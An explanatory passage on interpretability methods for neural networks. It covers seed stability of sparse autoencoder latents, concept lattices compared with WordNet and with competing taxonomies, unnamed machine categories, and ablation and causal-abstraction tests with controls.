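A hierarchy that appears in only one training run is weak evidence of what networks learn in general. Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent for other models, using a strict rule that pairs two latents only if each is the other's closest match and their directions are similar enough.

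A lattice can be stable across seeds even when the latents are not. Suppose one run has a latent for {sparrow, eagle}, while another has latents for {bat, sparrow, eagle} and {dog, sparrow, eagle}. The second run has no latent for birds alone, but its two latents intersect in {sparrow, eagle}, so birds are an extent in both lattices. A comparison across seeds should therefore count recurring extents, not just recurring latents.

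In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an autoencoder's learned parts matter by training autoencoders on activations from trained language models while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for how well individual latents identify human categories, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

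In one version, the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. This would be a good control for a concept lattice, because the encoder and its thresholds determine which inputs get crosses. If the lattice matched a taxonomy just as well with a random encoder, the match would come from how the trained network arranges its activations, not from the categories the autoencoder learned.

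An autoencoder can also cause a mismatch. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mostly the frequent features and missed the rare ones. A network could therefore represent a rare species for which the autoencoder has no latent, and the species would then be missing from the lattice.

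### WordNet as a standard

A comparison also depends on the quality of the taxonomy. In 2001, Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari, in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, examined the top levels of WordNet 1.6 and found four main problems:

- **Individuals among classes.** Macao and Palestine were listed alongside "trust territory", which is a kind of territory.
- **Different kinds of abstraction.** "Abstraction" covered set, time and space, but also attribute, relation and quantity, which they regard as concepts for describing other concepts.
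- **Roles above types.** A type, such as "person", applies to its members for as long as they exist, while a role, such as "student", can begin and end. WordNet placed "person" under "causal agent", which they consider a role, and they proposed removing that link.
- **Uneven generality.** Directly below "animal" were "chordate" and "larva", but also "domestic animal", "work animal" and "prey".

The last two problems directly affect a comparison with a lattice. A network that lacks the link from "person" to "causal agent" would score lower on recall, even though these critics consider that link a mistake. WordNet also includes "prey", which describes an animal's role in a hunt, so a network's category of hunters would fit better in WordNet than in a zoological taxonomy.

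WordNet 2.1 later added a separate link between individuals and their classes, and the 2025 edition of Open English Wordnet moved proper nouns into another resource. But "person" was still under "causal agent" in version 3.0, and two decades later Koeva and Hristov proposed relabeling most of the extra hypernym links, which would address much the same problem.

Fedzechkina and colleagues avoided WordNet because they found its hierarchy often unintuitive, citing Gangemi and colleagues. Instead, they wrote their own lists of ten domains with four members each, but such lists can be too easy. For example, the four animals are all land mammals, so the test cannot show whether the units they share represent animals or only mammals.

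Xiong uses WordNet as his standard, but he mentions an earlier argument that language models can form concepts missing from existing hierarchies. If so, comparing a model with such a hierarchy may underestimate what the model has learned.

Experts can also disagree. The traditional classification of vertebrates groups crocodiles with lizards as reptiles and treats birds as a separate class. Modern classification by descent groups crocodiles with birds, because their last common ancestor is more recent than the one either shares with lizards. For a sparrow, an eagle, a crocodile and a lizard, the two schemes have these classes with at least two members:

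| Scheme | Classes |
|---|---|
| Traditional | all four; {sparrow, eagle}; {crocodile, lizard} |
| By descent | all four; {sparrow, eagle}; {sparrow, eagle, crocodile} |

A network that reproduced the classification by descent perfectly would have a precision and recall of 2/3 against the traditional one. Because experts disagree about how to classify, a score as low as this may not indicate an error. A concept lattice can contain both schemes because its categories may overlap, so an analyst can compare the same lattice with each of them.

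### Categories without a name

A network's categories may also be coherent without matching any human scheme. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share may differ in detail.

Their best evidence comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The grandmasters were able to learn these concepts, which were new to them.

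Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that unnamed extents in a lattice are natural candidates. New words could also prevent overconfidence about apparent matches. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. The familiar name makes it easy to overlook how the unit's activation differs from human judgements of sentiment. Similarly, "mammals" may be too strong a name for the extent {dog, cat, bat}, since we can't tell from five animals how the unit would respond to a whale.

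Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow, while Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once machines surpass people, as AlphaZero did in chess. Xiong's larger models agreed better with human labels, but his attributes came from a list of human properties, so his test could not detect concepts outside that list.

An unnamed category may be noise. A few wrong crosses can create many extents, and the lattice alone does not show which extents are accidental. Even a strong statistical association does not show that a category is meaningful. Zhang and colleagues found latents that were active together 18 times as often as expected, but whose overlap had no recognisable meaning.

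The chess study suggests a better test. An analyst could show people examples from inside and outside an extent, then ask them to sort new inputs. If they sort them correctly, the category has a pattern that people can learn, even if no word exists for it. The pattern may still be incidental, such as branches in the background of the pictures, so the new inputs should vary in those details. Failure is harder to interpret because it may reflect the people tested. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they had the best chance of learning AlphaZero's concepts, and a weaker player's failure would not have shown that the concepts were noise.

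### Testing whether the network uses the hierarchy

A lattice shows which inputs activate which units, but a unit can be active for every mammal without affecting the network's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers intervene on a network to establish whether units affect its output. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers disable some units and record how the network's behaviour changes.

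Causal abstraction is a more systematic approach. As *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains, researchers first write a simple causal model of what they think the network does. They then change a variable in that model, make the corresponding change inside the network and check whether the model and the network give the same result.

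For a hierarchy, the simple model could be that the network recognises a dog as a mammal and infers from this that it feeds its young on milk. Suppose the network with units u1 to u4 can answer questions about the animal in a picture. The test could work as follows:

1. Choose one question about mammals in general, such as whether the animal feeds its young on milk, and one about a single species, such as whether it barks.
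2. For pictures of dogs, cats and bats, lower u1 to 0.1, its level for the two birds.
3. Check whether the answer about milk changes for all three animals, and for other mammals that were not in the table. The answer about barking should stay the same if the network links barking to dogs specifically.
4. Make equally large changes to other units. These should affect the answer about milk less.

If the answer about milk changed only for dogs and cats, the network would not be treating the three animals as one category for this question, even though u1 is active for all of them. If the answer changed for none of them, u1 might be irrelevant, or other units might carry the same information. Feature absorption creates a similar problem. If a general "dog" latent is already inactive for corgis, suppressing it cannot change the network's answers about corgis, even if the network treats them as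 dogs.

Concepts with several attributes are harder to test. The intent of birds is {u2, u3}, so suppressing u2 for a sparrow leaves u3 active without u2, a combination that no animal in the table has. The network's answers might change because its internal state is unusual rather than because it uses the category of fliers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also notes that single units often carry information about several concepts, so disabling one can have unrelated effects.

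*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* reports interventions on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined attributes and then use them to predict the class. The interventions corrected attributes at different levels of a lattice. Correcting general attributes helped when a model confused very different animals, while confusions between similar ones, such as dogs and cats, needed corrections to more specific attributes. The results show that a network can use the levels of a lattice when its designers build them in, but they don't show whether other networks use the hierarchies that analysts derive from their activations.

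Fedzechkina and colleagues borrowed their method for finding expert units from research on steering. In that research, changing the activations of a concept's experts led models to write about the concept, so such units can affect the output. But Fedzechkina and colleagues only counted shared units as evidence for a hierarchy. A direct test would be to suppress the experts that "animal" shares with the four species and check whether the model's text about all four changes.

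Interventions need controls too. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of how precisely researchers can edit a model through an autoencoder's latents, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. *SAEBench* reports higher scores for an untrained language model than for a trained one on a test that disables latents and measures the effect on classifiers, although the test's scores are not designed for comparing different models. To show that a category from the lattice matters, researchers should therefore check that intervening on its attributes has a more consistent effect across the category's members than the same intervention on an untrained network, or on equally broad attributes chosen at random.
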